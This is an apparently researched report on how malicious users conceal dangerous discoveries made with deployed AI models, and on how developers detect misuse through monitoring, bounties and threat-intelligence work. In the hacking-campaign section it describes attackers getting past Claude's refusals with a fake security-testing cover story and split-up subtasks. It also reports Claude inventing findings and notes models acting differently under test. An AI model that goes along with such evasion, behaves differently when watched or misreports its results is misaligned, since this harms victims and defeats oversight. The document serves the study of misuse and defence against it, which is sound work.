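# Concealment of dangerous discoveries by malicious users of deployed AI models

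## What developers expect to learn after a model is released

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains a model and runs it for users. Before a release, the developer's staff and outside experts test what the model can do and what harm it could help with. After the release, millions of people use the model in ways no tester thought of and learn much more about it. Crowd discovery is everything users learn this way. A small part of it consists of dangerous discoveries, which are findings that make harm easier, such as a way past the model's refusals, an ability nobody had tested, a workflow for fraud, or a software flaw found with the model's help. Developers hope to hear about these discoveries and fix whatever made them possible. Malicious users, who use a model for harm the developer forbids, would mostly prefer that developers neither hear about the discoveries nor make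 those fixes.

### What testing misses

One reason testing can miss rare dangerous answers is that it uses too few queries. A typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service handle billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from this mismatch. Suppose each query has an independent probability *p* of drawing some dangerous answer. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of producing the answer, while a billion queries from the public will produce it about a thousand times.

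Jones and colleagues tried to close this gap by extrapolation. They gave a model each query repeatedly, measured how often it produced the bad answer, and found that the highest rates in a set of queries rise along a predictable curve as the set grows. From 900 queries they could forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the forecast assumes that the public's queries come from the same distribution as the testers', which fits many people repeating known tricks much better than it fits one person who has thought of something new.

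In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) listed three faults of test suites besides their size: they cover too few kinds of use, their prompts don't resemble real ones, and models can often tell that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. To address these faults, they took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

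So real traffic carries information that handmade tests lack. The replay still underestimated one behaviour 21-fold, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the released model produced 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product. Engineers can probably reduce these differences.

Two other limits matter more for hidden misuse. The researchers expected to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic, or three conversations in 100,000, and one careful person working alone will never come near that. They also used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. The people with most to hide are therefore the least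 likely to be in the data. Neither limit is a defect for the researchers' purpose, which was to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

### The case for learning from release

Developers respond to the limits of testing with iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and using what they learn from real use to make the models safer. OpenAI has argued for this longest. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), an early statement of its case, describes nearly two years of selling access to GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model. OpenAI's researchers had prepared for political disinformation and malware. They stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model, but many of those actors were misusing it in ways the researchers had not foreseen or had expected to be rare, such as producing spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist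 fantasies.

OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 would produce because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles like those they had earlier written by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap made little difference to rule-breaking, and the team came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw attention to it, could be the bigger danger. They probably would not have learned this from a benchmark, since they wrote that the benchmarks of the time often failed to reflect the misuse they saw in practice.

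This is decent evidence that developers learn from releasing a model, but it comes entirely from the people OpenAI caught. The post acknowledges this problem and ends with an unanswered question about what kinds of incident might still be going undetected.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a later and undated statement, gives the reasoning behind the practice. OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump and thought caution meant holding models back, as it did at first with GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which can teach its makers how to handle the next, and so holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument depends on each model being only somewhat more capable than the last, so that what users find in it will usually be survivable and will still apply to its successor. A dangerous discovery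 that stays hidden weakens the argument, because the developer can't learn from it and carries the same weakness into a stronger model.

OpenAI restated the case in July 2026, after a model built for very long tasks behaved in ways that its tests had not captured. Staff paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is a good example of the method, but conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The model was in limited, monitored use inside the company, the model rather than a user misbehaved, and nobody there had a motive to hide the failure.

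Developers now release their most capable models in smaller steps. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through an access programme named Daybreak Blue (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It backed up the model's own refusals with classifiers (separate programs that read a model's traffic and flag or block forbidden content), a team that looks for misuse after the fact, and a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Starting with a small group limits the damage if something goes wrong. It also means that the developer learns first from people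 who are willing to share what they find, since most malicious users arrive only when access widens.

### Who finds things, and what they can hide

When real use of a model reveals something that testing missed, the user is the first to know. Whether anyone else hears of it depends a great deal on who that user is.

Researchers at universities, security firms and AI developers probe models as part of their job, and they generally want to publish or report what they find. Hobbyists probe models for fun or status and tend to post the results online, sometimes within hours. Ordinary users make discoveries by accident. They may not notice, and if they do, they may not know that anyone would want to hear about it. Malicious users keep quiet, partly because a trick soon stops working once the developer knows about it.

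The four kinds of finder differ in purpose, but all four can make the same discovery. A person can also change from one kind to another, and a developer reading a log often cannot tell which kind wrote it.

"Hiding" also covers several different acts. Users can hide a finding by telling nobody about it. They can hide their activity by making harmful requests resemble ordinary work, or by going through a reseller, which sells access to a model, often without permission, and mixes many customers' traffic together. They can also hide their identity, for instance by using somebody else's account.

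A developer can uncover one of the three and miss the others. Someone who uses a stolen API key, the code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense, may leave a complete record under the wrong name. The developer could use that record to fix a jailbreak without ever learning who was responsible. In other cases, investigators may know exactly who ran an operation and have read much of the traffic, but miss the one request in thousands that did something new.

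### From a discovery to a safeguard

For a dangerous discovery to make later models safer, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone makes the discovery.
2. It leaves a record that the developer holds.
3. Someone recognises the record as misuse, or at least as worth a look.
4. Someone understands what the user found and why it worked.
5. The developer changes its safeguards or its tests.

Iterative deployment works well for discovery, since millions of users will find things that a test team won't. A developer that runs its own model also doesn't need users to report what they find, because every request passes through its machines, including those from people who would never report anything. OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors on GPT-3 without needing any of them to confess.

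Developers may still have no record of what a user did. Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store the content of requests. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, and the developer sees none of that use. A malicious user may also split the work across several developers' models, so that each developer sees only a part, which may look innocent. OpenAI's investigators have found that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator who used more than one AI model.

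In this invented example, a developer catches a malicious user but learns little about what he discovered. In March, a man who runs rental scams finds a way of asking that gets a model to write letters from landlords who don't exist, which it normally refuses to do. The developer's classifiers look only for malware and weapons, so they don't flag his conversations, which are deleted after 30 days. In June, a bank sends the developer a batch of the letters. An analyst matches them to the man's account and the developer bans him, but the March conversations that showed how he got around the refusal are gone.

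By then the March conversations in which he worked out what to ask are gone. The analyst can see that he reuses a template and that the model complies, but not which of the template's many odd features makes it comply. She writes up the case as fraud. The ban protects some tenants, but the discovery has stopped at the fourth step. The next version of the model has the same weakness, and the man can open another account. If a hobbyist had found the same trick in March and posted it that evening, the developer could have tested a fix within days.

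### How developers report misuse

Nearly everything the public knows about such cases comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a developer gives its own account of misuse it has investigated and stopped. Security companies were publishing similar accounts of hacking groups long before AI labs began publishing theirs in early 2024. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, who work on OpenAI's reports, wrote a year later in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that OpenAI was the first AI lab to publish one. OpenAI was still publishing them in October 2026, when *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more covert influence campaigns.

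*Threat Intelligence*, a short page on the website of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how the company's team produces these cases. The team starts by detecting suspicious activity, using leads from its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners, and open sources, meaning material anyone can read. Investigators then work out what the actor was doing and how. They attribute the activity to a person or group where the evidence allows, and they ban the accounts to disrupt it. They use the findings to strengthen classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and share them with governments, partners or the public when they think it relevant.

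Compared with the five steps above, detection corresponds to recognising the misuse, investigation to understanding it, and strengthening to changing the safeguards. Attribution and disruption match none of the steps. A developer can identify a culprit and close every account without learning what the culprit discovered, and that discovery may be what matters to the victims. Two of the four leads listed come from outside the company, and when a case begins with one of them, the developer's own tools may have missed the misuse.

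An investigation can also uncover much more than its first lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of copied academic work and an index that ranked countries in Russia's favour. Much of the operation lay outside the record of model use that started the inquiry.

The fullest recent source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It follows reports from March, August and November 2025 and sorts its cases into seven harm areas: hacking, covert influence operations, surveillance, fraud and scams, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many of the groups have a GTG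 ("Generative Threat Group") number, which Anthropic gives to actors it has seen misusing AI. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Hacking and influence operations fill 77 of the first 142 pages in the version released on 10 September 2026, while scams and fraud fill four.

Apart from one distillation case, none of the detected misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because the safeguards on those models work, or because the people misusing them hide better. It is impossible to tell which from detected cases alone, and the same limitation applies to every report of this kind.

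The cases can provide dates and details of misuse that somebody meant to conceal. The questions are how long hidden misuse runs before the developer recognises it and bans the accounts, and whether the developer then learns what the user had found.

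## Why malicious users hide what researchers and hobbyists publish

A method of committing fraud with a model's help earns money only until the developer blocks it, so a fraudster has a reason to keep it secret. A researcher or hobbyist who finds the same method usually wouldn't have made money from it, and so loses no money by publishing it. A rough calculation can estimate how much a developer would have to offer before a malicious user would rather report a method than use it.

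### What a hidden method is worth

Suppose a method earns its finder *v* dollars a day. While he keeps it to himself, there is a chance *h* each day that the developer shuts it, for example because a classifier flags his traffic. If he discloses it, the daily chance rises to *p*. Something that has a chance *h* of happening each day takes 1/*h* days to happen on average, so a hidden method brings in about *v*/*h* in all, and a disclosed one about *v*/*p*. By disclosing, the finder gives up the difference:

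*v*(1/*h* − 1/*p*)

A user who finds a flaw and cares only about his own payoff will disclose it if the bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw) plus the value of the reputation he gains, minus the legal risk, is worth more to him than keeping the flaw secret.

In a hypothetical case, a fraud method earns $500 a day. The developer has a 1% chance per day of shutting it down while it stays hidden, and a 50% chance once someone has reported it. The method lasts 100 days on average and earns $50,000 if the fraudster hides it, but only two days and $1,000 if he discloses it. A $25,000 bounty wouldn't make up for the $49,000 he would lose by disclosing. A hobbyist who would never use the method has *v* = 0 and loses nothing by disclosing it, so a little admiration online is enough reason to post it.

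| Case (invented numbers) | *v* | *h* | *p* | What the finder gives up by disclosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudster, as above | $500 | 1% | 50% | $49,000 |
| Developer is slower to fix reported methods | $500 | 1% | 5% | $40,000 |
| Developer is twice as good at detecting hidden use | $500 | 2% | 50% | $24,000 |
| Small-time fraudster | $100 | 1% | 50% | $9,800 |
| Hobbyist | $0 | 1% | 50% | $0 |

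The chance of detection affects a fraudster's decision to report a method much more than the speed of the fix does. If the developer doubles its chance of catching hidden use, the fraudster's loss from disclosure falls by more than half, and the $25,000 bounty becomes just enough to make reporting worthwhile. If the developer fixes reported methods in two days instead of twenty, his loss rises by $9,000, which makes the same bounty less attractive. That's a poor reason to delay fixes, because other people will misuse a public jailbreak until it is fixed.

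The comparison leaves out a lot. Real finders don't know *h*, someone who thinks the developer is about to catch him may stop altogether, and some people report things because they think it's right. The biggest omission is probably that a malicious user has already done something wrong. To collect a bounty, he has to identify himself and explain how he knows the method works, and his legal risk could easily outweigh any sum a developer would pay.

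### People who attack models in the open

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people from many backgrounds who try to make language models fail. From the interviews, they defined this activity, known as red teaming, as "limit-seeking, non-malicious" and manual, with an "alchemist mindset" and a heavy dependence on teamwork. The teamwork alone is a strong reason for openness, since people who build on each other's tricks have to share them.

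But the description "non-malicious" partly reflects whom the researchers could interview. Scammers are unlikely to describe their methods to academics, and the researchers' definition would exclude any who did. The interviews are good evidence about the motives of people who share their discoveries, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people hide theirs.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted across 14 sources on four platforms, and traced them to 803 user accounts and 131 communities. Only 28 of those accounts, or about 3%, kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with nine prompts each on average. People were also moving from forums to websites that collect prompts of all kinds, where anyone could find a jailbreak without joining a community.

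Some of these prompts worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. This is hard to reconcile with the 50% daily chance of closure in the example above. A prompt can stay online after it has stopped working, so 240 days isn't a measured working life, but publishing a jailbreak in 2023 doesn't seem to have shortened its life by much. If so, there was little reason to hide one. Criminals also had little reason to look for their own when free ones worked so well.

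Developers now respond to jailbreaks faster. OpenAI, for example, investigates new ones around the clock (see the previous section). Jailbreaks that still work are therefore rarer than they were in 2023, and a user who posts one probably loses more than before.

People who disclose their discoveries can also earn money now. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Publicity can bring in money indirectly. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI using Claude in September 2026 and publicized the break-in. This was good advertising for a firm that sells security work, and a secret break-in would have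 provided none.

### Bounties and their conditions

Developers pay most for conventional security flaws. OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Developers pay less for jailbreaks, and only for some of them.

*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) invited the public in March 2026 to report abuse risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Eligible findings include text that hijacks another person's AI agent at least half the time and ways to evade account bans, which a banned fraudster would want. OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI leaves them to private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, such as biological weapons.

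OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of one such campaign. Participants had to find what OpenAI calls a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one, with smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. For a participant who thought he had a one-in-five chance of being first, the main prize had an expected value of $5,000, before accounting for his time.

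In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000, slightly more than the invented fraudster would give up by disclosing. He still couldn't claim it, because the programme covers biological safeguards and he writes letters from fake landlords. Applicants also have to give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement makes hobbyists choose between the money and public admiration, and some will prefer the admiration.

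Anthropic's bounties have had a similar focus. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, from the period of the company's early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased classifier system meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2026 Anthropic added a channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, run through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies. When export controls on Fable 5 ended, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded from a jailbreak incident that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks.

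Developers reasonably pay for the jailbreaks that could do the most damage, but this leaves someone who happens to find a better way to write scam letters with no obvious buyer except scammers.

Bounty programmes also ask researchers to identify themselves. Anthropic's security bounty requires them to open any test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their traffic with their HackerOne name. This takes an honest researcher little effort and explains logs that might otherwise look like an attack. A malicious user who complied would lose the anonymity his business depends on.

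Honest finders also have legal worries. Testing a jailbreak may require breaking the developer's rules, so they can lose their accounts and may fear legal action. Suppose a hobbyist values the credit for a finding at $200 and thinks there is a 1% chance that reporting it will lead to $50,000 of legal trouble. The expected cost of reporting is $500, which is more than the credit is worth, so the hobbyist says nothing. A developer can't tell this silence from a fraudster's but can end it much more easily.

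Companies try to reassure researchers with a safe harbor, a promise not to pursue people who do research in good faith. HackerOne lists Anthropic's earlier programme for reporting flaws, now closed in favour of the company's bounty, as covered by HackerOne's standard safe harbor. The listing's separate entry for an AI safe harbor is blank, which may mean only that nobody filled it in. The distinction could matter because a promise written with computer break-ins in mind might not clearly protect someone who used an ordinary account to ask a model for forbidden things.

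### How long software flaws stay secret

There is much better evidence on hidden software flaws than on hidden jailbreaks. In both cases, someone finds a weakness in a widely used product, the maker can fix it once it knows about it, and the finder has to choose between using, selling and reporting it.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the American research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit and the flaw it uses last 6.9 years on average after discovery. About a quarter last less than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so the finders had nearly all of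 its lifespan left to use it.

These figures also provide a rough check on the payoff comparison's assumption that a secret is equally likely to die on any day. With an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the exploits would then be dead after 2.0 years and a quarter still alive after 9.6. The real figures are 1.5 and 9.5, so the assumption fits fairly well, apart from some extra early deaths. It implies that the chance of dying on any given day is about 0.04%, which is 25 times lower than the invented 1%. A method that earned $500 a day for 6.9 years would bring in about $1.26 million, far more than any bounty mentioned above.

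A secret flaw can stop being useful because somebody else finds it. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover under 1% of a stockpile in 90 days, about 5.7% in a year and 40% over the full 14 years studied. They found that neither the type of flaw, the platform, nor whether the source code was open or closed predicted how long a flaw would last, though with 127 exploits in the analysis they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The owner of a secret flaw therefore has little idea whether it will last.

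Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery, which is when a second party independently discovers the same flaw. They examined more than 2,600 flaws and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Their first estimates for the two browsers were about three percentage points higher, but they checked by hand and found that many supposed rediscoveries in the Chrome records were repeat reports from one person or automatic duplicates from Google's own testing software.

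The two studies measured different things, so their figures don't really conflict. Herr and colleagues counted how often people who report flaws find the same ones, while Ablon and Bogart's RAND study looked at how often outsiders found flaws that a private group already had. Private groups may look for different flaws and use different methods. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws from those people find by reading code. The lower RAND figures are probably closer to what a malicious user faces, since that user is also outside the community that reports flaws.

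Rediscoveries also tend to cluster in time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Nobody noticed it for a little over two years, until researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within a few days of each other. A new tool or a fashionable target can lead many people to examine the same software at once, so a flaw that has stayed secret for years may then stay secret for only another week.

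### When somebody else finds the same jailbreak

An honest person who reports a hidden method can get it blocked without knowing that anyone was using it. In the example, the developer had a 1% chance per day of finding and blocking the fraudster's method on its own. Suppose there is also a 1% chance per day that a hobbyist finds and reports the same method, and that the developer quickly acts on the report. The method's expected life falls from 100 days to about 50, and the fraudster now gives up only about $24,000 by disclosing it himself. If only the first reporter gets the bounty, he also risks losing the bounty by waiting.

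*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) supports this reasoning for software. The study examined the bounty programmes for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and used the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard a flaw is to find. The researchers concluded that finding and patching flaws clearly makes it harder for attackers to find any. They also argued that a report's value depends on how likely an attacker was to discover the flaw before the company's own experts could fix it. By that standard, an unremarkable trick deserves a larger reward than a brilliant one if hundreds of fraudsters are about to find the first and nobody would have repeated the second.

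Rediscovery should be more common for simple jailbreaks than for software flaws. Anyone who can write a sentence can look for a jailbreak, and far more people talk to chatbots than read browser code. They also borrow from each other, so many try variations on the same few ideas. The probability formula of Jones and colleagues from the previous section applies here too. If honest users make 10,000 attempts a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular method, somebody will find it on about 1% of days. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the average wait is 10,000 days, or 27 years.

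Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense for techniques Anthropic knows about, but Anthropic can't rate a technique that only an attacker knows, even though that attacker already has it.

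Whether two jailbreaks are the same is also less clear than whether two software flaws are. A patch to one line of code usually stops everyone exploiting it. But two people may exploit the same weakness in a model's refusals with very different wording, and if the developer blocks only the wording a hobbyist reported, a fraudster's version may keep working. Honest finders also look mostly where they can earn money or recognition. They are more likely to test questions about pathogens than requests for fake tenancy letters, so very few people may be looking for some of the hidden methods.

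A jailbreak can become useless quickly because developers replace whole models within months, whereas an old flaw can remain in Chrome through many versions. OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty on 23 April 2026, ended testing of that model on 27 July and then accepted only findings on GPT-5.6. A hidden jailbreak may also work on the next model, but its owner can't count on it working for 6.9 years.

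A method can lose its value even if it still works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner finds the flaw. In the payoff comparison, *v* has fallen to zero while *h* is unchanged.

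Attackers seem to have trouble keeping whole workflows to themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic described a method for running largely autonomous attacks, which it had seen in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. By September 2026, it had found every class of actor it investigated using the method, and public tools could do much of the same. The original group lost its advantage whether other attackers worked out the method themselves or copied it from the tools or from each other.

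### Malicious users who share or disclose

Some people do better by selling a method than by using it. If the fraudster could sell his method to 20 people for $5,000 each, he'd make $100,000, even if the extra traffic led the developer to block the method within days. That is twice what he could expect from using it alone. People who are good at finding methods but bad at fraud have even more reason to sell, and someone who teaches methods for a fee needs students to know that he has some. Herr and colleagues note that malicious buyers of software flaws will almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes far more.

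Such a seller is still hiding from the developer, but selling makes that harder because he has to advertise, his customers may be careless, and an investigator can pose as one of them. In the RAND collection, flaws bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 for the collection as a whole. Ablon and Bogart suggest this may be a reason to find flaws in-house if a long life matters. The sellers may have offered the same flaws to other buyers, or held them for some time before selling, and the average alone doesn't show which.

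Other criminals avoid revealing their method by selling what it produces. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a hacking group known for stealing data and demanding payment, ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. His customers got the records without learning how he had obtained them.

According to Anthropic, another suspected affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. The claim may be a boast. If he did receive the payments, they fit the payoff comparison quite well, despite looking like a counterexample, because the payoffs can change over time. An attacker who prefers to hide a method will keep hiding it as long as *v*, *h* and *p* stay the same. He changes his mind when the method stops earning money or when he expects to get caught. Once he has taken a company's data and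 made his demand, he has little more to gain from the flaw that let him in, so he comes out ahead by reporting it for $5,000.

The attacker's bounty reports covered flaws in the victims' systems, so the victims could fix them, but Anthropic could not have learned from the reports how he had been using Claude. He also appears to have collected other people's bounty submissions to learn about his targets, so openness among honest finders can help attackers too.

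Some malicious users want their misuse to be seen. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Many asked in public replies, where Grok then posted the altered pictures. A secret picture would have served users who wanted to humiliate a woman in front of an audience much less well. xAI could see the requests as easily as anyone else, so limiting the harm depended on how quickly it chose to act.

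### Telling only those who can respond

Well-intentioned researchers also keep some discoveries secret. When they find a serious flaw, they often tell only the model's developer until there is a fix, to keep the details from people who might exploit the flaw. A malicious user hides a flaw mainly from the people who could fix it.

AI developers had to make this choice in 2026. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but they told everyone to move to the newer post-quantum standards, whose mathematics doesn't share these weaknesses. Both companies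 are bringing their own migration forward to the first half of 2027.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report reposted by the LessWrong user interstice (2026), traces private talks between the labs and the Trump administration back to the summer. The administration asked the labs to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The National Security Agency then warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected.

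Anthropic had handled an earlier set of findings differently. In July 2026 it published two attacks that its researchers had discovered with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both in detail because neither affected any system in use. Publishing them therefore carried little risk, and other cryptographers could learn from them.

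When Anthropic and OpenAI spoke up in December, they argued partly that others could make the same discoveries. Two companies had independently found weaknesses within months, although perhaps not the same ones. The labs pointed out that research also happens outside American labs, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Staying silent would have left defenders less time to prepare, and a rival might have found the weaknesses anyway.

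Telling only the people who can respond to a weakness works only if they act on it. Intelligence agencies defend some systems and break into others, and Herr and colleagues describe how governments sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can keep exploiting them. For months, the public had to trust that the agencies would try to get these weaknesses fixed rather than exploit them. The National Security Agency's warning on 2 December was the first public sign that they had.

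## Two hacking campaigns, one found by the developer and one by an outside firm

A spy who breaks into a computer network usually wants to stay there unnoticed, so he has at least as much reason to hide his methods as the fraudster in the previous section. In September 2025 Anthropic's own monitoring detected a group of hackers using Claude to spy. That December another attacker began using Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, learned how this campaign worked from conversations with Claude that the attacker had left publicly accessible online.

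### The campaign Anthropic detected

Nearly all public knowledge of the first campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Over the next ten days its investigators worked out how far the campaign reached. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Anthropic published the report on 13 November.

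The hackers tried to break into roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they succeeded in a handful of cases.

The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run them. They built software around it that tracked the campaign and gave jobs to several copies of Claude at once. An operator gave Claude a target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found, and the operator decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and keys, worked out what they gave access to, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operator approved the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

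Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. The human share of the time was roughly 1–14%, mostly below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. Choosing targets and planning may account for the difference. Anthropic says it looked at the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't explain how it turned them into a percentage.

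Claude also hindered the hackers because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied overwhelmingly on hacking tools that anyone can get. Its dangerous discovery was therefore a workflow that got a commercial model to carry out most of a break-in, and a cover story that kept the model from refusing.

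### A cover story and its limits

The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. This is a convenient cover story because real testers ask for many of the same things, and Claude had no way to check with the organisation supposedly being tested. The group's software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, so Claude worked on each without seeing their overall purpose.

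Rob T. Lee is chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, he discusses a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025 where Logan Graham of Anthropic testified about the campaign. According to Lee's account of the hearing, the hackers sent their traffic through a private network to hide where it came from. The group had thus hidden its identity as well as its purpose.

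The attackers had not hidden the volume of their activity, and Anthropic says the attack was detected because it was sustained. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, at several operations per second, a rate no human hacker could keep up. Lee quotes a much higher rate from Anthropic, "thousands of requests per second", but the company's full report doesn't support it.

### When the misuse began

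Anthropic says the cover story kept GTG-1002 unnoticed for long enough to launch its campaign, but it doesn't say when the group first misused Claude. The time from first misuse to detection is therefore unknown.

Lee provides the only figure that comes close, writing that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. If he's right, no more than about 24 days passed between that activity and the end of the ten-day investigation in which Anthropic banned the accounts. But he counts from the first *confirmed* attack, which may not have been the earliest. The hackers must also have built and tested their software before they used it on 30 targets. Some of that testing probably involved Claude, and Lee's figure would exclude it.

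Lee considers two weeks fast for such a complicated case. He says the state hackers he investigated a decade ago took three to six months to get from their first entry to their goal. But he worries that a model can do a great deal in that time. If a break-in sequence takes Claude at most four hours, as in Anthropic's example, two weeks leave time for 84 in a row, or nearly three for each target, and Claude was working on several targets in parallel.

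He also argues that the early stages of the attack took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security staff couldn't see them. This is true of planning and writing attack code, but not of scanning, because a scan has to reach the network it examines. Still, the developer may be the only outsider with a chance of noticing an attack while the attacker is preparing it.

At the hearing, a congressman asked whether the hackers might still be waiting and watching how Anthropic fixed the problem. Graham replied that sophisticated actors were already preparing for the next model. Hackers could also learn from the bans, since a group that loses its accounts finds out roughly how much activity Anthropic will tolerate.

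### Doubts about Anthropic's account

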